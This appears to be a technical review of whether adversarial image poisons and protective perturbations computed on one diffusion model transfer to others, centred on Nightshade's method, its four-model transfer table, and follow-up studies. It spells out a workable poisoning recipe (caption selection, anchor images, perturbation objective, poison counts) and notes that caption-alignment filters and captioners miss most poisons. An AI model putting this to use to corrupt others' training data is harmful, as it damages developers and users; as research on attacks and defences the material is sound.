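# Do Image Poisons Made Against One Diffusion Model Work on Others?

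## How an image poison is made, and what it depends on

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers train them on captioned pictures, mostly from the open web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the datasets behind models like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at 500 million to 5 billion images. The collectors filter these images lightly, mostly with an automatic check that the caption fits the picture. Anyone who posts pictures online may therefore be supplying training data, and someone who objects to the scraping can supply bad data on purpose.

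An image poison is a picture with a small, hard-to-see computed change that makes a model learn something wrong when it trains on the picture. A poisoned photo of a dog still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but a model that trains on enough of these photos begins to draw, say, cats when users ask for dogs.

The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, usually some version of Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download it. The target model is the one that later trains on the picture or, in some experiments, edits it. A perturbation transfers when it works on a target other than the surrogate it was computed on. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training set and run an open model, but who has no access to the target's training or deployment. The attack's success depends on how much the surrogate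 and the target have in common, and the two have to be compared part by part.

### The route of one picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to reduce the computation needed for training. For example, a developer might train such a model on a 512-by-512-pixel photo of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach".

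The image encoder E first compresses the photo x into a latent z = E(x), a small grid of numbers that keeps what a viewer would notice and drops detail that nobody would miss. With an eightfold reduction per side, one of the settings that Rombach and colleagues tested, the grid measures 64 by 64. The training program then picks a noise level t at random and mixes random noise ε into the latent:

zₜ = √aₜ · z + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

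At low noise levels aₜ is close to 1 and the latent is almost intact. At the highest levels aₜ is close to 0 and hardly anything of the photo remains. The denoiser, by far the largest network involved in making the image, receives zₜ, the noise level and the caption, which the text encoder has turned into a list of vectors. Layers inside the denoiser (cross-attention layers) link regions of the picture to words in the caption, and through them the text steers the image. The denoiser's job is to estimate the noise, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the average squared error of that estimate:

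L = average of ‖ε − denoiser(zₜ, t, caption vectors)‖²

To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser cleans it step by step, guided by the prompt, and the decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, then turns the finished latent into pixels. The decoder has no role while the denoiser trains, and the denoiser receives each training picture only as a latent.

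### What a trainer can replace

Developers can reuse or replace these parts separately. Rombach and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a developer can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many diffusion models. This reuse helps a poisoner, since two quite different models may share an image encoder. But developers had replaced nearly every part of Stable Diffusion by 2023, according to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

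| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | CLIP ViT-L plus OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Length of each text vector | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Denoiser parameters | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Autoencoder | original | original encoder, decoder trained further | same architecture, trained again from scratch |

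SDXL also works at about 1,024 pixels per side, while version 1 worked at 512. Its autoencoder has the same architecture as version 1's, but Podell and colleagues trained it with 256 images per step instead of 9, so its weights are different.

Recent papers propose replacing the encoder more drastically. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) noted that most diffusion transformers (models whose denoiser consists of transformer blocks) still relied on the original autoencoder's encoder, and proposed using a pretrained vision network instead. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this to general text-to-image training in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They used SigLIP-2, an existing network built for understanding images, as a frozen encoder and trained a new decoder for it. On two standard benchmarks, their model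 learned 4.0 and 4.6 times faster than a matched model that used the autoencoder of FLUX, a recent open image model. SigLIP-2 produces 1,152 numbers for each of 256 image patches, so its latents have a different shape from Stable Diffusion's. If many developers make this switch, perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion's encoder will be processed by a network with a different purpose and training history.

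A developer can also build a diffusion model without an autoencoder. These pixel-space models add and remove noise directly in the pixels, and Xue and Chen (2024) found in *Pixel is a Barrier* that nearly all attacks designed for latent models fail on them.

### Computing the change

Let x be the dog photo and y a picture of a cat that the attacker has picked. An encoder attack looks for a change d that brings the dog's latent close to the cat's:

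minimise ‖E(x + d) − E(y)‖² over d, with |dᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

The number b is the perturbation budget. A budget of 16/255 lets each colour value change by at most 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some methods limit the perceptual distance instead, most often with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. Nightshade allows an LPIPS distance of up to 0.07.

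The usual solver, projected gradient descent, starts from the unchanged photo. In each round it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would bring the latent closer to the cat's, moves every value a tiny step in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) used this objective with a plain gray image as y, because the goal was only to wreck edits.

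A toy encoder shows how a faint change in the pixels can become a large one in the latent. Suppose the encoder turns a patch of 100 gray pixels, each between 0 and 1, into a single number by adding them up with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. A dog patch comes out at 0.2 and a cat patch at 0.8. In the dog patch, the attacker adds 0.06 (roughly 16/255) to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.06 from every pixel with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.006 to the latent, so together they move it by 100 × 0.006 = 0.6, from the dog's value to the cat's. Random noise of the same strength moves the latent by only about 0.06 because it mostly cancels itself out.

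If a second encoder receives the same altered patch, and its weights have the same sign as the first encoder's on 75 of the 100 pixels, its latent moves by only 0.3. If the signs agree on 50, the latent does not move at all. Real encoders have many layers and are not simple sums, so the attacker has to search in small steps, but the alteration still depends on one particular set of weights.

The other main objective is the denoiser attack. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to make a painting look improbable to the model. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so they used the training loss as a stand-in for it:

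maximise the average of ‖ε − denoiser(zₜ, t)‖² over d, where zₜ is the noised latent of x + d

This is the loss from ordinary training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it, instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. In each round, the attacker draws a new noise level and new noise, then updates the pixels once. Salman and colleagues also tried a more demanding version, which pushes the final output of the editing process towards a chosen image. It ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so they computed gradients through only a few of the denoising steps. *DCT-Shield* (2025) and the survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, both sort methods by whether they target the encoder or the denoiser. Several methods add the two objectives together.

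Encoder and denoiser attacks are less distinct than their formulas suggest, because in a latent model even the denoiser attack has to reach the pixels through the image encoder, and most of its effect seems to arise there. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, compared pixel and latent changes for three methods, including the denoiser attack of Liang and colleagues. On a common scale, the latent change could be ten times the pixel change. When they perturbed the latent directly, with a budget about ten times larger, the denoiser's estimates stayed reasonable.

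Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *CAT* with different experiments. They applied nine protection methods to photos of faces, all with a budget of 16/255, and every one moved the latents further than random noise of the same budget did. They then fine-tuned a model on a single picture until it reproduced that picture from memory, and it reproduced the distorted latents about as well as the clean ones. The second test is thin evidence because it used one photograph, but it fits the other evidence that the denoiser learns accurately from latents that are already distorted. For a poisoner, this means that training will faithfully absorb a distorted latent, but only if the target's encoder produces one.

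### Poisoning, fine-tuning protection and editing protection

Researchers compute these perturbations for three purposes, one of which is poisoning, but most of the evidence on transfer comes from the other two. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the protective uses, separates methods that limit what a model can learn in training from methods that limit what a trained model can do with a picture. This distinction matters here because a poison has no effect until somebody trains a model on it.

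Poisoning a base model means corrupting the general model that all its users share. The poisoned images are a tiny minority of that model's training images. Shan and colleagues updated existing models on 100,000 new images, after those models had already learned each attacked concept from an average of 986,000 related clean images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of generated images that do not show the prompted concept, as judged by an automatic classifier or by human raters. Unpoisoned models have a rate of up to about 8 percent when judged by the classifier.

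In fine-tuning protection, the owner of some pictures perturbs them before posting, so that a stranger who fine-tunes a model on a few of them will fail to copy a face or a drawing style. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) tested this defence in *Anti-DreamBooth*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four photos per person with DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching a model a new subject, and generated 30 images per model and prompt. They measured the share of images in which a detector found no face (the face detection failure rate) and how closely each detected face matched the person's clean photos (identity similarity). With a basic prompt, protection raised the failure rate from 0.07 to 0.63 and lowered identity similarity from 0.63 to 0.33.

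Such a test does involve training, so if a fine-tuning protection works on an unfamiliar target, the distortion has survived that target's encoder and the model has learned from it. But the effect weakens quickly when clean images are mixed in. When Le and colleagues replaced some of the protected photos with clean ones, the failure rate fell from 0.63 to 0.50 with one clean photo, to 0.29 with two and to 0.08 with three, which is practically the level without any protection. In that last case a quarter of the photos were still protected, and a poisoner can expect to control a smaller share of the relevant training images. When Shan and colleagues turned Glaze, a style protection for artists, into a poison, they needed about 800 images per concept, which is no better than attaching wrong captions to ordinary pictures.

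The goals also differ, because a protector only needs to spoil the output, while a poisoner needs the model to produce something specific, such as cats. In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, the variants that steered the perturbation towards a chosen image left the failure rate at 0.07 and identity similarity only slightly lower. Success for fine-tuning protection on some model is therefore only weak evidence that a poison would work there. Failure is stronger evidence that a poison would not work, since a poison computed in the same way would have to pass through the same encoder and compete with far more clean data. It is still not proof, because a poison aimed at a better-chosen concept might do more with the same budget.

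Editing protection adds a perturbation meant to spoil the output when someone asks an already trained model to change the picture, so it involves no training. Salman and colleagues compared edits of the protected picture with edits of the clean one, counting a larger difference as better protection. On FID, a common measure of distance between sets of images where higher means less alike, their encoder attack scored 130.6 and their attack on the full editing process scored 167.6. Random noise of the same strength scored 82.57, although by their account it left the edits almost unchanged to the eye. A raw edit score is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the score for random noise.

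When used to study poisoning, an editing test mainly tests the target's encoder. If the edits come out normal, the perturbation has probably not moved the latent much, and a poison built from it would have little effect on a model trained on it. This inference needs some care, because an editor that adds a lot of noise can hide a distortion. Broken edits are weaker evidence, because they show that the latent moved but not that it moved towards anything in particular. For example, Salman and colleagues perturbed a photo of two men with the encoder attack and asked the model to show them at a wedding. The result had visible flaws, but the men were wearing wedding suits.

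### What separates the surrogate from the target

Attacks are usually classed as white-box or black-box, depending on the attacker's access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the target itself. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only surrogates, so the perturbation must transfer to the target. Zhang and colleagues add a gray-box category for cases where the surrogate and target share known components, such as a public base model. Of 34 methods against editing and other uses of finished models, they classify nine as white-box, 17 as gray-box and only eight as black-box.

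Le and colleagues argued that their white-box setting was realistic because Stable Diffusion was the only large text-to-image model with public weights. That assumption was fair in early 2023, but it is a poor one now that trainers can also choose FLUX and other open models.

"Black-box" is also a loose description of a test, because at least five things could have changed between the two models and the term does not specify which did.

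The autoencoder matters most if the damage happens in the image encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are different models, but according to Podell and colleagues they use the same encoder, so an image of a given size has the same latent in both. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) instead changes only the encoder, retraining it on noisy images so that their latents match the original encoder's latents for the clean versions. When a protection fails after this swap, the paper takes that as a sign that the perturbation is tied to one specific encoder. That reading seems a little generous, since the new encoder was also trained to ignore noise, which makes it a countermeasure as well as a different encoder.

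An encoder attack never uses the denoiser, so the poisoned latent is the same whichever denoiser trains on it. A different denoiser may still need more or fewer examples to learn from that latent. In principle, a denoiser attack can lose more of its effect when the denoiser changes, because its gradients come partly from the surrogate's denoiser.

The text encoder handles the caption, not the pixels, so it affects which words the model associates with the distorted latent. Le and colleagues tested a related change, in which the person fine-tuning the model used a different made-up word for the subject than the researchers had assumed. The face detection failure rate dropped from 0.63 to 0.34, but identity similarity hardly changed (0.30 against 0.33). They did not swap the text encoder on its own.

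Transfer can also depend on resolution, which is easy to overlook. Each model works at its own input size, and resizing a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a fine-grained perturbation. Because input sizes differ, *Anti-I2V* (2026), which protects photos against video generators, resizes its perturbed images for each target model in its transfer tests. Zhang and colleagues class resizing and a change of model as separate kinds of stress, so a test that combines them cannot show how much each contributes.

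Finally, the training data determines how much clean material the poison has to outweigh. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, where each attacked concept had on average 2,260 related clean images, several hundred times fewer than the 986,000 behind each concept in the pretrained models. A poison can therefore fail on a model trained on far more clean data, even if that model uses the same encoder as the attacker. Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL changes the autoencoder, text encoders, denoiser, resolution and training data together, so a single success rate for that move cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Zhang and colleagues ask future transfer studies to state how the source and target models are related, and in particular whether they share a checkpoint or a component.

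## Nightshade: one poison tested on four models

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade to corrupt one concept at a time, such as "dog", in a general text-to-image model. They tested it on four models, including cases where the surrogate and the target were different. The test is close to the attacker's real problem, because the attack works only if the target trains on the poisoned pictures and then draws the wrong thing. The first version of the study, *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*, came out in October 2023. Shan's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, repeats the experiments with a few changed figures and no newer models.

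### Making the pictures

Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw cats for people who ask for dogs. The attacker starts with a pool of ordinary captioned pictures and runs every caption and the word "dog" through the surrogate's text encoder. Nightshade ranks the captions by cosine similarity, or how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the vector for "dog". "A dog portrait" should rank above a caption about a picnic where a dog happens to appear. The attacker then randomly picks as many captions as the attack needs from the top 5,000, so that a defender cannot find the same ones by rerunning the ranking. It is unclear how strict this filter was in practice, because Shan gives 5,000 as the size of both the pool and the shortlist.

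Next, the attacker repeatedly prompts the clean surrogate with "a photo of a cat" to generate one image for each caption. Nightshade uses these generated pictures, called anchor images, instead of cat photos from the web, which vary too much. The generated cats are typical, so they all pull the target in roughly the same direction. To replace one art style with another, the attacker prompts the surrogate for paintings in the destination style.

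Each chosen caption came with a natural photo x, in this case of a dog. The attacker pairs it with one anchor y and searches for a change d:

minimise ‖F(x + d) − F(y)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(d) − 0.07, 0) over d

F is the surrogate's image feature extractor, which in a latent diffusion model is the image encoder. Minimizing the first term therefore moves the dog photo's latent close to the cat's, as in any encoder attack. The second term penalizes changes that exceed the perturbation budget, an LPIPS distance of 0.07 between the original photo and the changed one. At a distance of 0.05 the penalty is zero, so only the first term affects the search. At 0.09 the penalty is α times 0.02, and it keeps growing with the distance. Projected gradient descent would instead cut back any change that exceeds the budget.

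Shan and colleagues cropped the photos to 512 by 512 pixels and ran 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, on each. Each photo took an average of 94 seconds on one Titan RTX graphics card, so 200 poisons take just over five hours. Each finished poison looks like a photo of a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its latent resembles a cat's.

The procedure uses the surrogate's text encoder to rank the captions, its generator to produce the anchors, and its feature extractor to guide the perturbation. An attacker who changes the surrogate changes all three.

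Nightshade's advantage over earlier perturbations probably comes from its choice of captions and anchors, since its perturbation is a fairly ordinary encoder attack. Glaze images carry a similar perturbation, yet Shan and colleagues needed 800 of them to poison a model, about as many as with unperturbed pictures that had the wrong captions. On SDXL, the mislabelled pictures had an obvious effect at 1,000 images and none at 500.

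Glaze moves each artwork's features towards a restyled copy of that artwork, so every poison has a different target. Shan argues that clean training data is noisy and its updates to the model partly cancel out, so a few poisons can outweigh it if their updates all point in the same direction.

### Four models, two kinds of judge

Shan and colleagues trained one target, the latent diffusion model LD-CC, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. Each training run took eight days on an A100 graphics card, which helps explain why they trained only one model this way. The clean model had an FID of 17.5, close to the 16.8 of a version trained on all 3.3 million pairs. For the other three targets, they continued training finished models on 100,000 random pairs from LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images.

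| Target | Training in the experiment | Earlier training data | Where it adds and removes noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | from scratch, 1 million pairs | none | latents |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | update on 100,000 pairs | LAION, about 600 million | latents |
| SDXL | update on 100,000 pairs | internal data, over 600 million | latents |
| DeepFloyd | update on 100,000 pairs | LAION, about 600 million | pixels |

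Nightshade attacked 121 concepts. Ninety-one were everyday objects from the MSCOCO image dataset, such as dogs, boats and cars, and 30 were art styles, from impressionism to anime. The attack paired each concept with a random destination concept of the same kind, so an object became another object and a style became another style.

To score an attack, the researchers prompted the poisoned model for 1,000 pictures of the concept. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, then sorted each picture into one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. Each picture sorted into the wrong category counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers also recruited 185 people online, who each rated 20 pictures on a five-point scale for how accurately the prompt described them. The two lowest ratings counted as a success.

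### Results with a matching surrogate

In the first round of tests, the attacker used a clean copy of the target model as the surrogate, which is the easiest case. Nightshade needed about 100 poisons, less than a fifth of what mislabelled pictures required. The success rate was 70 to 80 percent with 50 poisons and above 84 percent on all four models with 200. The pictures that CLIP still classified as correct were often flawed. One poisoned SDXL model, for example, drew a dog with six legs. Human raters considered 40 percent of the pictures that CLIP classified as correct usable after 25 poisons, and 20 percent after 50.

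The damage spreads to related words. In SDXL, 100 poisons aimed at one concept had an 85 percent success rate on that concept and 76 percent on its closest neighbours in the text encoder's vector space, which are often synonyms. A user therefore usually cannot avoid a poison aimed at "dog" by asking for a "puppy". The rate was 69 percent for somewhat more distant concepts, 22 percent for the next group, and 5 percent for the roughly 1,900 most distant ones, the same as in a clean model. In Stable Diffusion 2, the success rate with 500 poisons was still 84 percent after further training on 200,000 clean images.

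Many separate attacks can also damage a model as a whole. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, and its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for a model that outputs random noise. But the update combined those 25,000 poisons with 100,000 clean pictures, so a fifth of the training data was poison. LD-CC had ten times as much clean data, and similar damage took 500 poisoned concepts.

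As Shan and colleagues added clean pictures of the attacked concept and its synonyms in LD-CC, the number of poisons needed for a 90 percent success rate rose linearly. It was about 2 percent of the number of related clean pictures, so 50,000 clean pictures required about 1,000 poisons.

While the three models were being updated, the poisons competed with far fewer related pictures than the size of the original datasets suggests. An average concept has about 986,000 related pictures in pretraining sets of roughly 600 million. If the concept is equally common in the update, a random 100,000 pictures contain only about 160 related ones, fewer than the 200 poisons in the transfer tests. An update with 50 million pictures would contain about 80,000 related ones, and by the 2 percent rule an attacker would need about 1,600 poisons per concept. That figure is an extrapolation from a model trained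 from scratch, but it gives an idea of how much the small update helps the attacker.

### The transfer table

For the transfer test, Shan and colleagues made 200 poisons per concept with each of the four models and tested each set on all four. The table gives the dissertation's attack success rates, as judged by CLIP. The last column, calculated from the others, is the mean for the three targets that differ from the surrogate.

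| Surrogate | LD-CC | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd | Mean on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 83% |

When surrogate and target match, the average success rate is 91 percent. The twelve mismatched pairs average 82.6 percent, so guessing the target wrong lowers the attacker's success rate by about eight points. The lowest rate is 72 percent, for LD-CC's poisons on SDXL, which is still far above the 8 percent maximum for clean models.

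These percentages understate the loss from a mismatched surrogate, because 200 poisons are already close to the maximum effect. With a matching surrogate, 50 poisons give 70 to 80 percent. LD-CC's 200 poisons therefore did to SDXL roughly what 50 well-matched ones would have done, so the attacker needed about four times as many pictures for the same effect. The table covers only the 200-poison dose, and tests with 25 or 50 might well have shown a wider gap between matched and mismatched pairs. Those smaller doses matter to an attacker who cannot control how many pictures a scraper collects.

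Some of the four targets are easier to poison than others. Poisons made on other models average 88 percent success on LD-CC, probably because it had not already learned about dogs. SDXL is the most resistant, at 77 percent. Comparisons between surrogates are therefore fairest on the same target. On SDXL, for example, poisons from LD-CC, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd reach 72, 78 and 80 percent, against 91 percent for SDXL's own.

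SDXL is the best surrogate, with attack success rates of 85 to 90 percent on the other models. On DeepFloyd, its poisons match DeepFloyd's own at 90 percent, which is puzzling because DeepFloyd has no autoencoder. Shan suggests that SDXL makes stronger poisons because it is a better model and extracts image features that generalise more widely, and cites earlier work on transfer that found the same.

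This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A better model also generates better cat images to use as anchors, and it ranks the captions with different text encoders. SDXL's lead could come from its anchors rather than its features. LD-CC's poor results as a surrogate fit both explanations, because a model trained on only a million images probably generates poor anchors too. Pairing SDXL's anchors with LD-CC's image encoder, and LD-CC's anchors with SDXL's, could separate the two explanations.

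Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Four of the twelve mismatched figures differ by one to five points in the first version, *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*. The largest change is for SDXL's poisons on Stable Diffusion 2, which fell from 90 percent in the first version to 85 percent in the dissertation. They did better than Stable Diffusion 2's own poisons (87 percent) in the first version but worse in the dissertation. Other conclusions hold in both versions, including that SDXL is the best surrogate and that the lowest figure is 72 percent.

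### Why a high score means that the poison transferred

Some poisons work on any model. If an attacker captions a picture of a cat as "a dog", every model that trains on it gets the wrong caption, whatever its encoder. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, painted small logos into training pictures so that a model would later add the logo to its own images. They call the method model-agnostic, because the logo is in the picture itself and nobody has to optimise it for a particular network. In either case, a high success rate on several models would be little evidence of transfer.

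A Nightshade picture has no such visible content. If the perturbation does nothing to the target's features, the target trains on an ordinary photo of a dog with a caption about a dog, which is a good training example. Two hundred of these should leave the success rate unchanged, below 8 percent, or improve the model slightly. So when the rate rises to 72 percent or more, the perturbation must have affected a model that the attacker did not use to compute it.

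CLIP counts any picture outside the right category, so a model that draws clean cats can get the same score as one that draws unrecognisable dogs. For matched pairs, Shan shows pictures in which the destination concept is clearly visible from about 100 poisons on. The transfer table has no separate count of pictures that show the destination concept, and no human ratings. It also has no row for dog photos with random changes of the same visible size, which would show how much of the damage comes from noise alone. Noise is unlikely to explain the 72 percent, but adding the row would settle the question with little extra work.

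### How different the four models are

Shan and colleagues describe the mismatched pairs as cases where the attacker and the trainer use different architectures, different training data, or both. Some pairs differ more than others. Stable Diffusion 2 kept the original image encoder, SDXL has a retrained one and DeepFloyd has none. For LD-CC, the researchers followed the training configuration of Rombach and colleagues, who trained one autoencoder and reused it for many models. LD-CC and Stable Diffusion 2 therefore probably have the same encoder or closely related ones.

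If LD-CC and Stable Diffusion 2 have the same encoder, the 76 percent for LD-CC's poisons on Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't measure transfer between encoders. The poisoned latents would be as close to their anchors in the target as in the surrogate, so the drop from 87 percent would have to come from LD-CC's captions and anchors.

Surprisingly, the averages differ little when the pairs are grouped by encoder. The two pairings of LD-CC with Stable Diffusion 2 average 81.5 percent. The four that cross between the original autoencoder family and SDXL's retrained one average 81.3 percent, and the six that involve DeepFloyd average 83.8 percent. If most of a perturbation's effect arose in one particular image encoder, the first group should average much higher than the others. Perhaps the encoders are similar enough for the poison to survive, or some other part of the procedure contributes more to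 the effect than the formula suggests. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because there are so few pairs and the training scenario changes along with the model.

The training data overlap too. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd were both pretrained on LAION, and all three updates drew on LAION-5B, which also supplied the photos for the poisons. Shan and colleagues did keep those photos out of the 100,000 update pictures, and took them from outside the part of LAION that the pretrained models had mostly learned from. Only LD-CC and SDXL have clearly separate training histories.

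All the pretrained models date from 2023 or earlier, and one team ran every test. An attacker in late 2026 would more likely face a transformer with a newer autoencoder, and the table includes no such model.

### Tests by other teams

No other team appears to have published a rerun of the four-by-four table. A few researchers have tested Nightshade on narrower questions.

In an appendix, Jang and colleagues explain why poisons of this type would not suit their own goal of placing logos. They perturbed various dog photos towards a single cat picture, and the model trained on them drew that cat whatever the prompt said. A prompt for a dog playing in a pool produced the same cat and no pool. When they used many different cat pictures as targets, the effect faded and the model mostly kept drawing dogs. They show example pictures but give no success rates, and they did not test transfer.

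This seems to conflict with Nightshade's published procedure, which gives every poison its own anchor. But the anchors all come from one short prompt to one model, so they may be similar enough to act almost as a single target, unlike a varied set of cat images. If so, the attack depends heavily on how uniform the anchors are, and the surrogate that generates the most consistent cats may make the best poisons.

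Shan and colleagues did test varied prompts, using over 300 for each concept, such as "a blue dog" or a dog in the style of Van Gogh. The success rate stayed between 89 and 91 percent in a poisoned SDXL. Those figures don't resolve Jang and colleagues' objection, because producing the same cat for every prompt would also count as success. One of Shan and colleagues' examples is evidence against the objection, though. When they poisoned "dog" towards cats and "fantasy art" towards impressionism in the same model, a prompt for a dog in fantasy style produced a cat in something like an impressionist style, which takes more than reproducing one stored picture.

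In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) tested the Nightshade app that the Chicago team released to artists. They used it to protect against fine-tuning, which is not its main purpose. They ran 20 of Januseva's digital portraits, which had never been online, through the app. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The model showed no sign of concept poisoning. In a survey of 71 people, the average rating for similarity to Januseva's style was 47.4 percent with Nightshade and 58.4 percent without protection. Two computed measures of similarity showed no reduction.

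Januseva and Zarina attribute the lack of a poisoning effect to differences between their experiment and the original one, which is fair. They used 20 pictures, far fewer than the 100 that Nightshade usually needs, and asked the model to copy a style, with captions that listed hair, clothes and expressions. But their set-up could register a perturbation, since images protected with Mist, a tool that pushes pictures towards a chaotic pattern, lowered the similarity rating to 17.3 percent at the default setting. The study had one target model and no matched case for comparison, so it is a warning about small numbers of poisons and provides little evidence about transfer.

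### Networks that the poison barely affected

Shan and colleagues also report a case where the perturbation mostly failed to carry over, which helped the attack. Dataset builders often run an alignment model, a network like CLIP that scores how well a caption fits its picture, and discard the pairs with low scores. At a setting that also removes 10 percent of clean pairs, this filter caught 89 percent of mislabelled pictures but only 47 percent of the Nightshade poisons. Removing those poisons lowered the attack's success by less than four points.

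Shan attributes this to the networks' different tasks. An alignment model has to retrieve the right text for a picture, so it attends mainly to high-level content. A diffusion model's image encoder has to rebuild the picture faithfully, so it is more sensitive to fine detail. A perturbation that exploits fine detail leaves the overall impression of a dog mostly intact.

However, the filter flagged nearly five times as large a share of poisons as of clean pictures, so the perturbation or the choice of pictures left some trace in the alignment scores. Filtering had little effect on the attack in large part because the researchers used 300 poisons in this test. About 160 were left after filtering, still more than the attack needs. An attacker with only 100 poisons in the dataset would be left with about 50, and filtering would weaken the attack more.

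Trainers can also replace the original captions with ones from a captioning model. This would neutralize the poison if the captioner labeled the image a cat, because training would then pair the cat-like latent with the word "cat". Shan and colleagues tried this on LD-CC and SDXL with BLIP, an open captioning model. BLIP mostly wrote captions with the poisoned concept or something related to it, and the attack's success fell by less than six points. Such captioners build on alignment models, so this result follows from the previous one. An attacker who wants to mislead the captioner has to compute a different perturbation.

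Detectors built for these tools do far better. LightShed, which the University of Cambridge says learns the characteristics of the perturbations from public examples, identified Nightshade images with 99.98 percent accuracy and then removed the perturbation. Because it relies on examples from a known tool, it is a bigger threat to people who use the released app than to an attacker with a private variant.

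The alignment result may matter more for transfer than the detectors do. The four target models in the table either encode pictures with a network trained to reconstruct them or work on the pixels directly. Tong and colleagues instead used SigLIP-2 as the image encoder of their text-to-image model, and SigLIP-2 was trained mainly to match pictures with text, as CLIP was. If Shan's explanation is right, such a model should treat a Nightshade poison computed on SDXL much as a person would, as a photo of a dog with a suitable caption.

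## From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 and SDXL: what a retrained autoencoder changes

The four models in Nightshade differ in so many ways that it is hard to trace any of its results to one part. The Stable Diffusion models are easier to compare because their developers changed fewer parts at first. Version 2.1 has a new text encoder but, according to Podell and colleagues, the same image encoder as version 1.5. SDXL has a new autoencoder, new text encoders and a new denoiser, and works at twice the resolution of 1.5. If perturbations act mainly through the image encoder, most of their effect should carry over from 1.5 to 2.1, but much of it should disappear in SDXL.

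*A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes the autoencoder of version 2.0 as essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. That agrees with Podell and colleagues that the encoder is shared, if the fine-tuning changed only the decoder.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) tested this in practice with image editing. It computed encoder attacks separately on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, used each set against all three models, and measured with CLIP how well the edited pictures matched the prompt, with lower scores meaning more damage. On 2.1, clean pictures scored 32.03, and the three sets of perturbed pictures scored 30.60, 30.65 and 30.62. If 2.1 had a noticeably different encoder, the set computed on it should have done the most damage there, but it did no better than the others.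 This doesn't prove that the weights are identical, but the three encoders appear to be interchangeable for an attacker.

### Face protections made on version 1.5

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, tested protection against fine-tuning on both steps. They perturbed four photos each of ten people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 12/255, then used LoRA to fine-tune 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL on the perturbed photos. They generated pictures of each person with the fine-tuned models. Their face score is the share of pictures in which a detector finds a face, multiplied by how closely those faces resemble the person's clean photos. A low score means the protection worked.

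The table gives their scores. The percentages, calculated from those scores, show how much each protection lowered the unprotected score on the same model.

| Protection made on 1.5 | Fine-tuned 1.5 | Fine-tuned 2.1 | Fine-tuned SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 (58%) | 0.191 (58%) | 0.687 (none) |
| ACE | 0.224 (45%) | 0.313 (31%) | 0.701 (none) |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 (24%) | 0.338 (26%) | 0.693 (none) |
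| CAAT | 0.334 (18%) | 0.364 (20%) | 0.685 (none) |
| AdvDM | 0.343 (16%) | 0.367 (19%) | 0.696 (none) |
| Park and colleagues | 0.070 (83%) | 0.076 (83%) | 0.461 (30%) |

PhotoGuard is Salman and colleagues' encoder attack, and AdvDM is Liang and colleagues' denoiser attack. ACE steers the denoiser's output towards the latent of a chosen image, and CAAT computes its perturbation while fine-tuning the surrogate's cross-attention layers.

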